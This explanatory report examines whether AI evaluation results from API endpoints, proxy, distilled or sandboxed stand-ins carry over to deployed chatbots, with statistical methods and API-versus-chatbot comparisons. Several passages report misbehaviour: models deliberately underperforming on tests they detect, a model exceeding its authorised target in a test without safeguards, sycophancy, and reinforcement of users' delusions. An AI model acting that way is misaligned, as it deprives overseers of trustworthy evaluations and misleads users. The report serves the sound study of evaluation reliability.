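# Do AI evaluation results carry over from the tested version to the deployed system?

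## What is tested and what is deployed

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how often it makes mistakes, or whether it will help with something dangerous. Developers publish evaluation results when they release a product, and buyers, journalists and regulators treat those results as facts about the product. But the evaluator has often tested something slightly different, such as the same model accessed in another way, a smaller related model, or a copy confined to a simulated computer. Evidence is needed to determine whether the results also hold for the product people use.

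A *model* is a trained neural network. It consists of *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. A language model uses its weights to assign a probability to every possible next fragment of a given text. Developers save the weights many times, during training and after later adjustments, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*. People use a checkpoint only as part of a *deployed system*, which combines the model with everything else that shapes its answers, such as hidden instructions, memory, search, filters and the software that spreads requests over servers. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) calls the model the core engine and the system the complete product around it. The institute warns that a model with strong leaderboard scores may still fail once a company has combined it with its own data,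 filters and workflows.

### One question, from keyboard to screen

Suppose someone opens ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and types "What should I have for lunch?" The steps that follow are well documented, but their exact order is partly a guess because providers do not publish their whole pipeline.

Software first chooses which model will answer, a step known as *routing*. In ChatGPT, the choice depends on the user's subscription plan and settings, according to OpenAI's late-2026 help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. A subscriber who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at most "thinking levels" (how much the model reasons before it replies), but GPT-6 Astra at the level called Pro. Someone on the free plan gets GPT-5.6 Luna. A user on the $200 plan who exhausts the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro drops automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking. OpenAI also wrote in an earlier version of the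 page that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". Knowing that someone used ChatGPT is therefore not enough to identify the model that answered, and knowing that they selected GPT-6 may not be enough either.

The chosen model receives a *system prompt* before the user's question. The operator writes these instructions, and the user usually never sees them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, explains in *System prompts* that its website and apps place one at the start of every conversation and that it sometimes revises the text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the published prompts of two successive Claude models. The newer prompt adds a section that forbids reproducing lyrics and an instruction to keep responses brief, which would presumably shorten the lunch advice too.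 The prompt can also change while the model's name stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had different prompts in October 2025 and January 2026. When Willison asked the newer of his two models about a rule missing from the published text, the model's reply attributed the rule to further blocks that the app adds for memory, search and other features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic does confirm that it leaves some versions unpublished.

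A system prompt can reduce a model's safety weaknesses. In the system card (the report a developer issues alongside a model) for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described weaknesses in some areas of child safety and wrote that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. Those updates are not part of the model, so they do not reach customers who call it from their own software. These customers presumably have to supply a fix themselves.

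Memory may then add facts about the person. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives nearly the same example, in which a user once mentioned liking Thai food and ChatGPT may take that into account when the user asks about lunch. Memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps, according to OpenAI. The system may also search the web for restaurants or look something up in a database, then add what it finds to the text the model reads, which engineers call *retrieval*. The model may now have pages of text to work from, including just six words from the user's current message.

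The model then produces probabilities for the next fragment of text, or *token*. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so at a low temperature it picks the most likely token almost every time, while a high temperature gives the others more of a chance. In a chat product, the provider sets the temperature. Because the draw is random, a user who asks about lunch twice can get noodles the first time and soup the second.

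Filters may check the question, the answer or both. OpenAI describes real-time checks around GPT-5.6 that can delay or refuse some biology and cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 has additional safety measures for capabilities open to misuse. A test run with such measures switched off does not measure the deployed product. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test. That figure is evidence of Sol's tendencies, but it does not estimate how often the version customers use would do the same.

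Last comes display. The website turns the model's raw text into headings, links and, in recent versions of ChatGPT, pictures and interactive elements.

### The same question through an API

A researcher can skip the website and send the six words through an *API*, an interface that lets one piece of software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The caller then has to choose many of the settings. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' health questions this way in *Challenges of Auditing*. They specified the 5 March 2026 snapshot of GPT-5.4 and left the system prompt empty. They set reasoning effort to high and switched on web search because the chat version they wanted to match had extended thinking and search. They enabled neither reasoning nor tools for the lighter GPT-5.3 Instant, and they left the remaining settings at their defaults.

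The API leaves out the website's routing by subscription, the provider's chat instructions and any memories saved about the user. The model has tools only if the caller requests them. The caller can often set the temperature, and the answer comes back as plain data rather than on a web page. A researcher can restore some of the website's setup by hand, for instance by pasting in a published system prompt. But Pu and colleagues point out that providers do not document all the settings of the consumer product, so nobody outside the company can fully reproduce it.

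In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that models often score differently on the same questions when reached through an API than through a chatbot interface. They divided the path a question takes into nine layers and marked which of them an outsider can control. An outsider can hold the wording of the question constant and vary the system prompt and sampling settings, but cannot see the serving software or the exact checkpoint on either route.

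### Four kinds of stand-in

A *stand-in* is whatever an evaluator tests in place of the deployed system. The most common stand-in is the API endpoint, and Singapore AISI expects most evaluators to work through one. The endpoint may use the same weights as the website, but it lacks the product built around them. When a company builds its own app on the API, the deployed system is the endpoint plus that company's code, so a test of the endpoint can match one product much more closely than another.

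A *proxy model* is a different model, tested in the hope that it resembles the one of interest. It may be a smaller model, an earlier checkpoint, or a model deliberately built to show some flaw. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, Terra and Luna. Luna is the fastest and cheapest, so an evaluator with little money could test it and draw conclusions about Sol. The substitution also happens by accident. A published score for Sol is a proxy result for anyone on ChatGPT's free plan, because Luna answers their questions.

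A *distilled model* is a student network trained to imitate another model, its teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to a large number of prompts and adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. Evaluators may want a student because they can run it on their own hardware and inspect its weights, while the teacher is available only through a company's API. The student learned from the teacher's answers to the prompts in its training set, so evaluators would need to test how closely it matches the teacher on other prompts.

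A *sandboxed copy* keeps the original model but replaces its environment. If the lunch assistant can also order and pay, testers will not want it to place real orders with a real card, so they run the model on an isolated machine with a simulated restaurant and bank. Singapore AISI recommends isolation so that tests do not affect live services, and it also asks evaluators to reproduce tool outputs faithfully. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because a simulated bank never exactly matches a real one and the model may recognise the difference.

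### Closeness and depth

Evaluations differ in how closely the test matches the product and in how much of the system the evaluator can examine. With *black-box access*, an evaluator can only submit inputs and see outputs. With *white-box access*, the evaluator can also examine the model's weights and its internal activity, which is the numbers that pass through the network while it computes an answer. There are levels of access between these two, and there are proposals about which evaluators should get which level.

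Deeper access to a model does not necessarily make for a better test of the product. An engineer at the company who has every weight of a checkpoint from two months before release can study that network in complete detail and still miss whatever the company changed in those two months. A person using the chat website is testing the real product but can't see inside it, so they can't tell whether a new checkpoint, a revised system prompt or a filter caused a particular answer.

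### Why evaluators use stand-ins

The most ordinary reason for testing through an API is that chat websites are slow and awkward to test. Researchers can copy answers out by hand, but Pu and colleagues note that this is hard to scale when providers keep updating their models. Wang and colleagues automated a web browser instead and limited themselves to 150 queries in any three-hour window. One set of standard tests they wanted to use has 28,659 questions, which would have taken about 24 days at that pace, so they used a condensed version with 858. Terms of service can also restrict automated testing. OpenAI's agreement for ChatGPT Enterprise prohibits "automatically or programmatically extracting data". An API is meant for automated use, and it makes a test easier to repeat because the caller can name a dated snapshot where the provider offers one, fix the settings and start every question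 with no history.

Companies keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders look for substitutes they can inspect. Evaluators also keep their test questions secret, because a model that has seen them in training will score too high. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, doesn't publish its main test tasks, requires model providers to agree not to retain them, and turns off web search because a search could leak a task onto the open web. Turning off search is a sensible precaution, but it means that ARC Prize tests models without a tool that many products give them.

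A developer that wants to know whether a model is safe to release has to test it before it has any users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, covers "pre-deployment evaluations". Such tests can only use a stand-in for the deployed system, and the company may still revise the system prompt or tighten the filters after launch.

### One model, two scores

A case from September 2026 shows how much the surroundings can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, infer the goal and plan. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the games.

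A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a *harness*, to play a game. The harness describes the board to the model, extracts the chosen move from its reply, makes the move, and controls how much of the history goes into the next prompt. For example, ARC Prize's harness accepts either a free-text reply that contains the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action.

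In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for the model on the same unpublished set of games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction* to condense the earlier part of a long conversation.

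The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings, so they are not quite a fair pair. ARC Prize gives results for both harnesses at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, without averaging, so a difference of a point or two within the right-hand column means little. The gap between the columns is more meaningful because it appears in all six rows and is always at least 35 points.

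OpenAI had described the likely mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

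OpenAI reports that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex use both settings, so the Provider Adapter matches those products more closely in this respect. A developer who builds an app on the API and simply cuts off old messages may get something closer to the lower score. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. Custom harnesses also call for caution. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its testers knew, with a harness they had written by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the high score came from human strategy built into the software, whereas the Provider Adapter manages context in a general way.

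People tend to repeat scores without the test setup that produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also printed. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from a different one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol but about two-fifths smaller than the advertised one.

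## What it means for a result to transfer

Both of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are sound measurements, but it could be a mistake to apply either one to a third setup, such as an app a company has built on the API. Some notation helps show what that step assumes.

We write r(S, P) for the rate of some behaviour in system S on inputs P. For the lunch assistant, the behaviour could be recommending a dish with peanuts to a user who has mentioned a peanut allergy. S is the product, including its system prompt, memory and filters. P is the mix of conversations that users with this allergy have with it, and r(S, P) is the share of those conversations in which the assistant makes the mistake. The evaluator usually has only a stand-in S′ in place of S and a set of test conversations P′ in place of P, so they can only estimate r(S′, P′).

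The result *transfers* if r(S, P) lies within a stated margin of r(S′, P′). For safety claims, it often matters only that the deployed rate is not much higher than the tested rate. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since any result would transfer if the margin were wide enough.

The definition of transfer has to mention the inputs as well as the systems. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025) make this point about engineering simulations in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, using the example of substituting y = x for y = sin x. Nobody can say how good the substitute is without specifying a range for x. It is within 1% of the true value up to an angle of about 14 degrees, but 57% too high at 90 degrees. Likewise, an API endpoint may be a very good stand-in for a chat product on arithmetic but a poor one on questions that trigger the product's filters.

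### Where the error comes from

The difference between the number the evaluator reports and the number they want splits into three parts:

reported rate − r(S, P) = [reported rate − r(S′, P′)] + [r(S′, P′) − r(S, P′)] + [r(S, P′) − r(S, P)]

The first bracketed term is measurement error, which comes from the grader and from random variation in a finite sample. The second is the effect of testing a different system on the same inputs. The third is the effect of giving the deployed system different inputs.

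Invented figures show how these errors can combine. The grader reports a failure rate of 1.0%, but the stand-in's true rate on the test conversations is 1.4%, because the grader doesn't count satay as containing peanuts. The product's rate on the same conversations is 0.9%, because a filter catches some bad recommendations. In real use the product's rate is 2.1%, because users often mention the allergy in passing and ask about lunch ten messages later. The three errors are −0.4, +0.5 and −1.2 points, totalling −1.1. The reported 1.0% is close to the product's 0.9% only because the grader's error and the system's error nearly cancel.

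The split depends on the order of the steps. A filter may affect some inputs more than others, so changing the inputs before the system could change the size of each part, though the total stays the same.

*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a real performance gap in a similar way. In a 2025 study by Bean and colleagues, a language model found the right diagnosis in 95% of cases when it received a single question written by a doctor. When patients consulted the model in conversation, only 34% could identify their condition afterwards, no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues attribute 12 of the 61 points to the patients' less complete questions and 19 to the back-and-forth of conversation. The remaining 30 points come from the step between the model's answer and the patient's conclusion, where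 the study switches from counting the model's correct answers to counting the patient's.

### Five kinds of claim

The claim that a behaviour *can occur* is the easiest to transfer. One reproduced example is enough to establish it for the tested version. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's laboratory, expresses the strength of such evidence as a ratio. If a test procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced harmful output is about 100 times as likely from a model that is capable of it as from one that isn't. When the behaviour is rare, a clean result is almost as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one. The example carries over only if the product uses the same weights, some user can send a similar input, and nothing around the model blocks the answer. If a filter does block it, the claim remains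 true of the model but not of the deployed system.

A claim about the *rate* of failure is much more demanding, because anything that shifts the rate matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, so an error in the rate produces a proportional error in the forecast. If the estimated rate is 0.1% but the true rate is 0.3%, the expected number of failures in a million queries is 3,000 rather than 1,000. The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful outputs, and the broadest also counts non-refusals and gibberish.

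A large error in test scores doesn't change which of two systems ranks higher if it affects both equally, as when the test conditions add five points to each score. But when the scores are close, a small change in conditions can reverse the order. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods for storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the weights, and drawing a different sample reversed their order in 5 of 8 comparisons. A one-point lead in a test of stand-ins is therefore weak evidence about which deployed product is better.

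The claim that *a new version is better or worse* requires only the change between versions to carry over, not the level. Two versions from the same company usually share most of their surroundings, so more of the error should cancel than in a comparison between companies. But companies also revise the surroundings when they release a model, as Anthropic did when it gave a newer Claude an instruction to keep replies brief. If a similar instruction leads the new lunch model to omit the peanut warning, the product may get worse even though the model makes fewer allergy mistakes on the bare API.

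The hardest claim to transfer is that a behaviour is absent or below some bound. Sampling cannot show that a behaviour never occurs, so in practice the claim is always about a bound. The rare inputs that would trigger the behaviour are also the ones a test set is most likely to lack. A single failure in the tested version can therefore be more informative about the deployed system than thousands of successes.

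### The transfer argument

Someone who quotes a stand-in's rate as the product's rate relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The stand-in has the same weights as the deployed system.
2. The surroundings are the same, including the system prompt, tools, memory, filters and settings.
3. The test inputs are similar to the ones users send.
4. The grader counts the same events that matter in use.
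5. The model does not change its behaviour because it is under test.

If all five premises hold and the sample is large enough, the deployed rate will be close to the measured one. The rates can also be close when a premise is false, since two quite different models can fail equally often. An evaluator who drops a premise needs other evidence that the rates agree.

Researchers often have to assume that the tested and deployed models have the same weights. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares ChatGPT with two API endpoints and assumes that the underlying models are identical, because OpenAI's documentation describes the endpoints as a way to evaluate the chat models. The assumption is reasonable, but outsiders can't confirm it. Wang and colleagues matched models by their names and documentation and call the match approximate. The assumption would be false if, for example, the provider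 served a compressed copy. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In 145 of them, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

A model's surroundings differ between an API and a chat website, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. The premise that test inputs resemble real ones fails in the healthcare study, because real patients write less complete questions than doctors do and ask follow-ups.

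Singh provides an extreme case for the premise about measurement. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and graders use software to find the final answer in the model's text. Changing only this software raised one model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output. This is one model on one task, but the difference is larger than any effect of compression in the paper.

The most difficult premise to establish is that a model behaves the same way under test as in deployment, because more testing may not help. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model recognises the test at the start and adopts a policy of caution throughout, ten thousand clean answers provide little more information than a single observation of that policy, because it determines all of them. Kaur's conditions for a sound inference are a large enough sample, representative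 inputs and robustness beyond the specific prompts, but none of these covers a difference between the tested system and the deployed one.

### Validity and transportability

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with exams and questionnaires. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies their vocabulary to AI and quotes Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, an API test can be valid evidence that a model can write a certain kind of malicious code without being good evidence that ChatGPT does so for 2% of the people who ask.

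Wang and colleagues use *context validity* to mean the extent to which a measurement made in one environment holds in another. They distinguish it from how realistic the input and the task are. A test has *criterion validity* if its scores track a standard that people already trust. When a test stands in for deployment, the natural standard is the rate at which the deployed system shows the behavior being measured. *Predictive validity* is the form of criterion validity in which the standard is a later outcome. A test before release needs predictive validity, but nobody can check its forecast for that release until people are using the product.

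Evaluators often measure criterion validity with a correlation, which can mislead. If a stand-in scores every model exactly ten points too high, its scores correlate perfectly with the product's and rank the models correctly, but every rate is wrong. Even when results transfer perfectly, the test itself may be bad. If the peanut test is a poor measure of food safety in general, it is just as poor when the evaluator runs it on the product.

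Validity concepts help name what can go wrong, but they do not specify when a transfer is justified. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and set out to state those assumptions. Their theory of *transportability* concerns the effects of treatments, so applying it to AI failure rates is an analogy. In their opening example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can predict the effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles results for each age by New York's age distribution.

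An evaluator can do the same with kinds of conversation. Suppose the lunch product fails in 0.5% of conversations where the user states the allergy in the latest message, and in 4.5% where the user mentioned it in passing earlier. If 10% of the test conversations are of the second kind, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4.5% = 0.9%. If 40% of real conversations are of the second kind, the rate in use is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 4.5% = 2.1%. To calculate the rate in use from the product's own test results, the evaluator only needs to know how common each kind is in use. If the results come from a stand-in, the stand-in must also fail as often as the product on each kind for the calculated rate to be right.

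The choice of what to weight by depends partly on what causes the difference between the two groups. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age in their example with language skill, which has no effect on the treatment but correlates with age. The results need adjusting if New Yorkers' language skills differ because they are older, but adjusting introduces an error if they simply learn earlier. Both explanations can fit the same data. Similarly, real conversations may be longer than test conversations, and whether to weight by length depends on whether length itself makes the assistant forget the allergy.

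Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a *selection diagram*, which draws causes as arrows and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism stays the same. An effect is transportable if the trial's results and observations of both populations determine a single answer in every model that fits the diagram. A researcher who has to mark every variable can't use the original experiment and has to work from the new setting alone. An outsider who knows nothing about a provider's pipeline is close to that position.

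### Zero failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose an evaluator runs the stand-in on 10,000 independent test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.03%, and smaller when p is higher. The evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the stand-in's failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n operations without a certain complication, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n, provided n is above 30.

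The 0.03% is a bound on r(S′, P′). To get a bound on r(S, P), the evaluator has to add an assumption about how much worse the deployed system could be. If its rate is at most k times the stand-in's, its bound is k times as high:

| k | Bound on the deployed rate | Failures per million conversations at the bound | Clean trials needed to bring the bound back to 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 300 | 10,000 |
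| 3 | 0.09% | 900 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the inputs differ, simple arithmetic can give k. If no kind of conversation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, and the failure rate for each kind stays the same, the overall rate can grow by at most a factor of k. In the peanut example, conversations with a passing mention are four times as common in use, so k is 4, though the rate rose by a factor of 2.3. If a kind of conversation occurs in use but never in the test, no finite k is guaranteed to hold. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives a bound for protection systems when the mix of demands in operation differs from the mix in testing.

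If the systems themselves differ, the evaluator has to measure k or argue for a value. They could compare how often the stand-in and the product make a more common mistake, though the ratio between those rates may not hold for rare mistakes. An imperfect grader adds another factor, so the bound doubles if the grader misses half of all failures.

The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) points out that the 95% confidence level is only approximate if the evaluator checks after every conversation and stops when the number looks good enough, and that the count starts again when the mix of tasks changes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks. But this bound applies to the evaluation's own inputs,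 so whether the result transfers to other inputs remains an open question.

A clean run is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a run with one failure would shift them that way by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites an older result from software reliability that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes very many trials.

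Products also handle far more conversations than any test includes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a test can therefore miss failures that will occur in use, even if its inputs are perfectly representative.

### Is 91% the same as 92%?

Suppose the stand-in answers 92% of 200 questions correctly and the product answers 91% of another 200. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.72), but a test with so few questions could miss a fairly large difference. The standard error of the difference is √(0.92 × 0.08/200 + 0.91 × 0.09/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the stand-in's lead runs from −4.5 to +6.5 points, which is too wide to establish that the two are about equally good.

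Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", nearly always on the basis of a non-significant result. He recommends a procedure called *two one-sided tests*, which reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference is small. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points. One test is used to rule out that the stand-in is at least 3 points better than the deployed system, and the other to rule out that it is at least 3 points worse. If both possibilities are ruled out at the 5% level, the researcher may call the systems equivalent within 3 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

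In the example, the 90% interval runs from −3.6 to +5.6, and the two tests give p = 0.24 and p = 0.08, so neither is significant. The data show neither a difference nor equivalence, an outcome Lakens calls undetermined. By his formula, the evaluator would need about 1,480 questions per system for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the true difference were zero. If the product were one point worse, the evaluator would need about 2,400 for the same chance.

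An evaluator needs fewer questions if both systems answer the same ones, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong then add noise. If the systems disagree in this way on 5% of questions, about 480 questions are enough. Disagreement can be much higher even when scores are similar. When Singh tested two versions of one model, one of them compressed, on 1,000 GSM8K problems, their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but one was right and the other wrong on nearly 18% of the problems. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, while Lakens's stricter formula gives about 3,800. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had a margin set in advance.

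Two systems can also be detectably different and still equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points between the two languages. Four models showed statistically significant differences between the languages, but none larger than 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may be sensible for puzzle scores, but it would be useless in the peanut example. If a stand-in fails 0.1% of the time and the product fails 1% of the time, they are less than one point apart, but the product fails ten times as often. For rare failures, the margin has to be a ratio, like k in the zero-failure bound.

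## Differences between API results and the chatbot people use

Researchers have directly checked whether API results hold for chatbots by putting the same questions to both. They have done this with school maths, stereotypes, patients' questions, pseudo-science and conversations with a user who seems to be losing touch with reality. The results differed on all of these topics, with the model doing better through the API on some and worse on others.

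### Scores on standard tests

The largest comparison, by Wang and colleagues, covers seven systems: two ChatGPT models (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking), three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Between March and May 2026, they sent each question to each system five times through the API and five times through the chatbot.

The researchers removed as many differences between the two routes as an outsider can. They switched off memory and other personalisation, and used a new browser profile for every run. Software waited until all the chat windows and API requests for a question were ready, then submitted them within seconds of each other, so an update to a model was unlikely to affect only one route. The researchers turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They could not turn off search in Gemini,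 so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with a request not to search. They stripped the formatting from the answers and graded both sets with the same software.

Six of the nine tests measure general ability. They include GSM8K (maths problems), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two words fills a gap in a sentence). The other three cover reliance on stereotypes (BBQ), expert factual questions (AA-Omniscience) and *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with whoever is asking.

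All seven systems scored higher on average through the API than through the chatbot, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points. The API score was significantly higher in 40 of the 63 comparisons (seven systems on nine tests), and the chatbot score was significantly higher in two, both with GPT-5.3 Instant.

Some of the gaps look small only because the scores are close to 100%. On GSM8K, the seven systems averaged 98.7% through the API and 97.0% as chatbots, so they made more than twice as many mistakes as chatbots. GPT-5.3 Instant got 1.7% of the problems wrong through the API and 6.7% in ChatGPT. If those mistakes were dangerous, the multiplier k from the zero-failure bound would be about 4.

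The largest gap on the general tests was on WinoGrande, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API but 75.0% in ChatGPT. Guessing would score about 50%. The gap had a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five runs, so an evaluator who ran the comparison once could have found a much larger or smaller gap. Two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong 95.9% of the time through the API, but only 77.5% in ChatGPT. Across all systems and tests, these rates were much closer, at 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chatbots.

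Wang and colleagues write that changing the access route can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. The comparison holds for the size of the differences but not their direction. GPT-5.4 Thinking's scores differed by 5.0 points on average between the API and the chatbot. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, both tested through the API, differed by 4.5 points on average, regardless of which scored higher. But the newer model scored lower on eight of the nine tests, so going back a version would usually have raised accuracy on them.

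### Which system comes first

Someone choosing between products may care more about how they rank than about their exact scores. Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the seven systems' ranking through the API matched their ranking through the chatbots. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.52 over the nine tests.

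The correlations for individual benchmarks vary widely around the average. On AA-Omniscience, where the API scores ran from 14% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. On GSM8K it was 0.07, but all seven API scores lay between 97.9% and 99.1%. With scores that close, much of the disagreement may be noise. API rankings seem to be a reasonable guide to chatbot rankings only when the differences in score are large.

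Two models from the same company can also rank differently through the API and in the chatbot. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API, but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in ChatGPT. A company choosing by API score would have picked the model that did worse in the product. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% on the website. Haiku's lead is too small to show that it is better there, but Sonnet's five-point advantage disappeared.

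### Flattery, delusions and pseudo-science

The sycophancy test produced the biggest gaps. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of its 100 pairs contains an original post whose author the forum's readers judged not to be in the wrong, and a rewritten version in which the author is at fault. A model that sides with the author both times counts as sycophantic on that pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 27.4% of pairs through the API and on 55.8% as a chatbot. Six of the seven systems were more sycophantic as chatbots, and GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly less so. Excluding this test reduces the headline result, an average API advantage of 3.4 points, to about 2.3.

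API tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, as they did in longer conversations with an older model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers wrote or selected 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and similar themes, and used each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who is easily drawn into strange ideas. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

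Two assistants graded each reply. They marked every instance of four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help, and gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The total strength per reply came out as follows:

| | Harmful behaviour, API | Harmful behaviour, ChatGPT | Helpful behaviour, API | Helpful behaviour, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
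| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than it was in ChatGPT, with a difference in harmful behaviour of about 2.7 standard errors. GPT-5 looked somewhat better through the API, but the evidence for this is weak. There were only 14 conversations per condition, and GPT-5's results differed by less than two standard errors for helpful behaviour and well under one for harmful behaviour.

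GPT-5 behaved less harmfully than GPT-4o both through the API and in ChatGPT, but the size of the improvement did not carry over. Harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API and by a factor of 3.3 in ChatGPT, so users would have experienced the smaller improvement.

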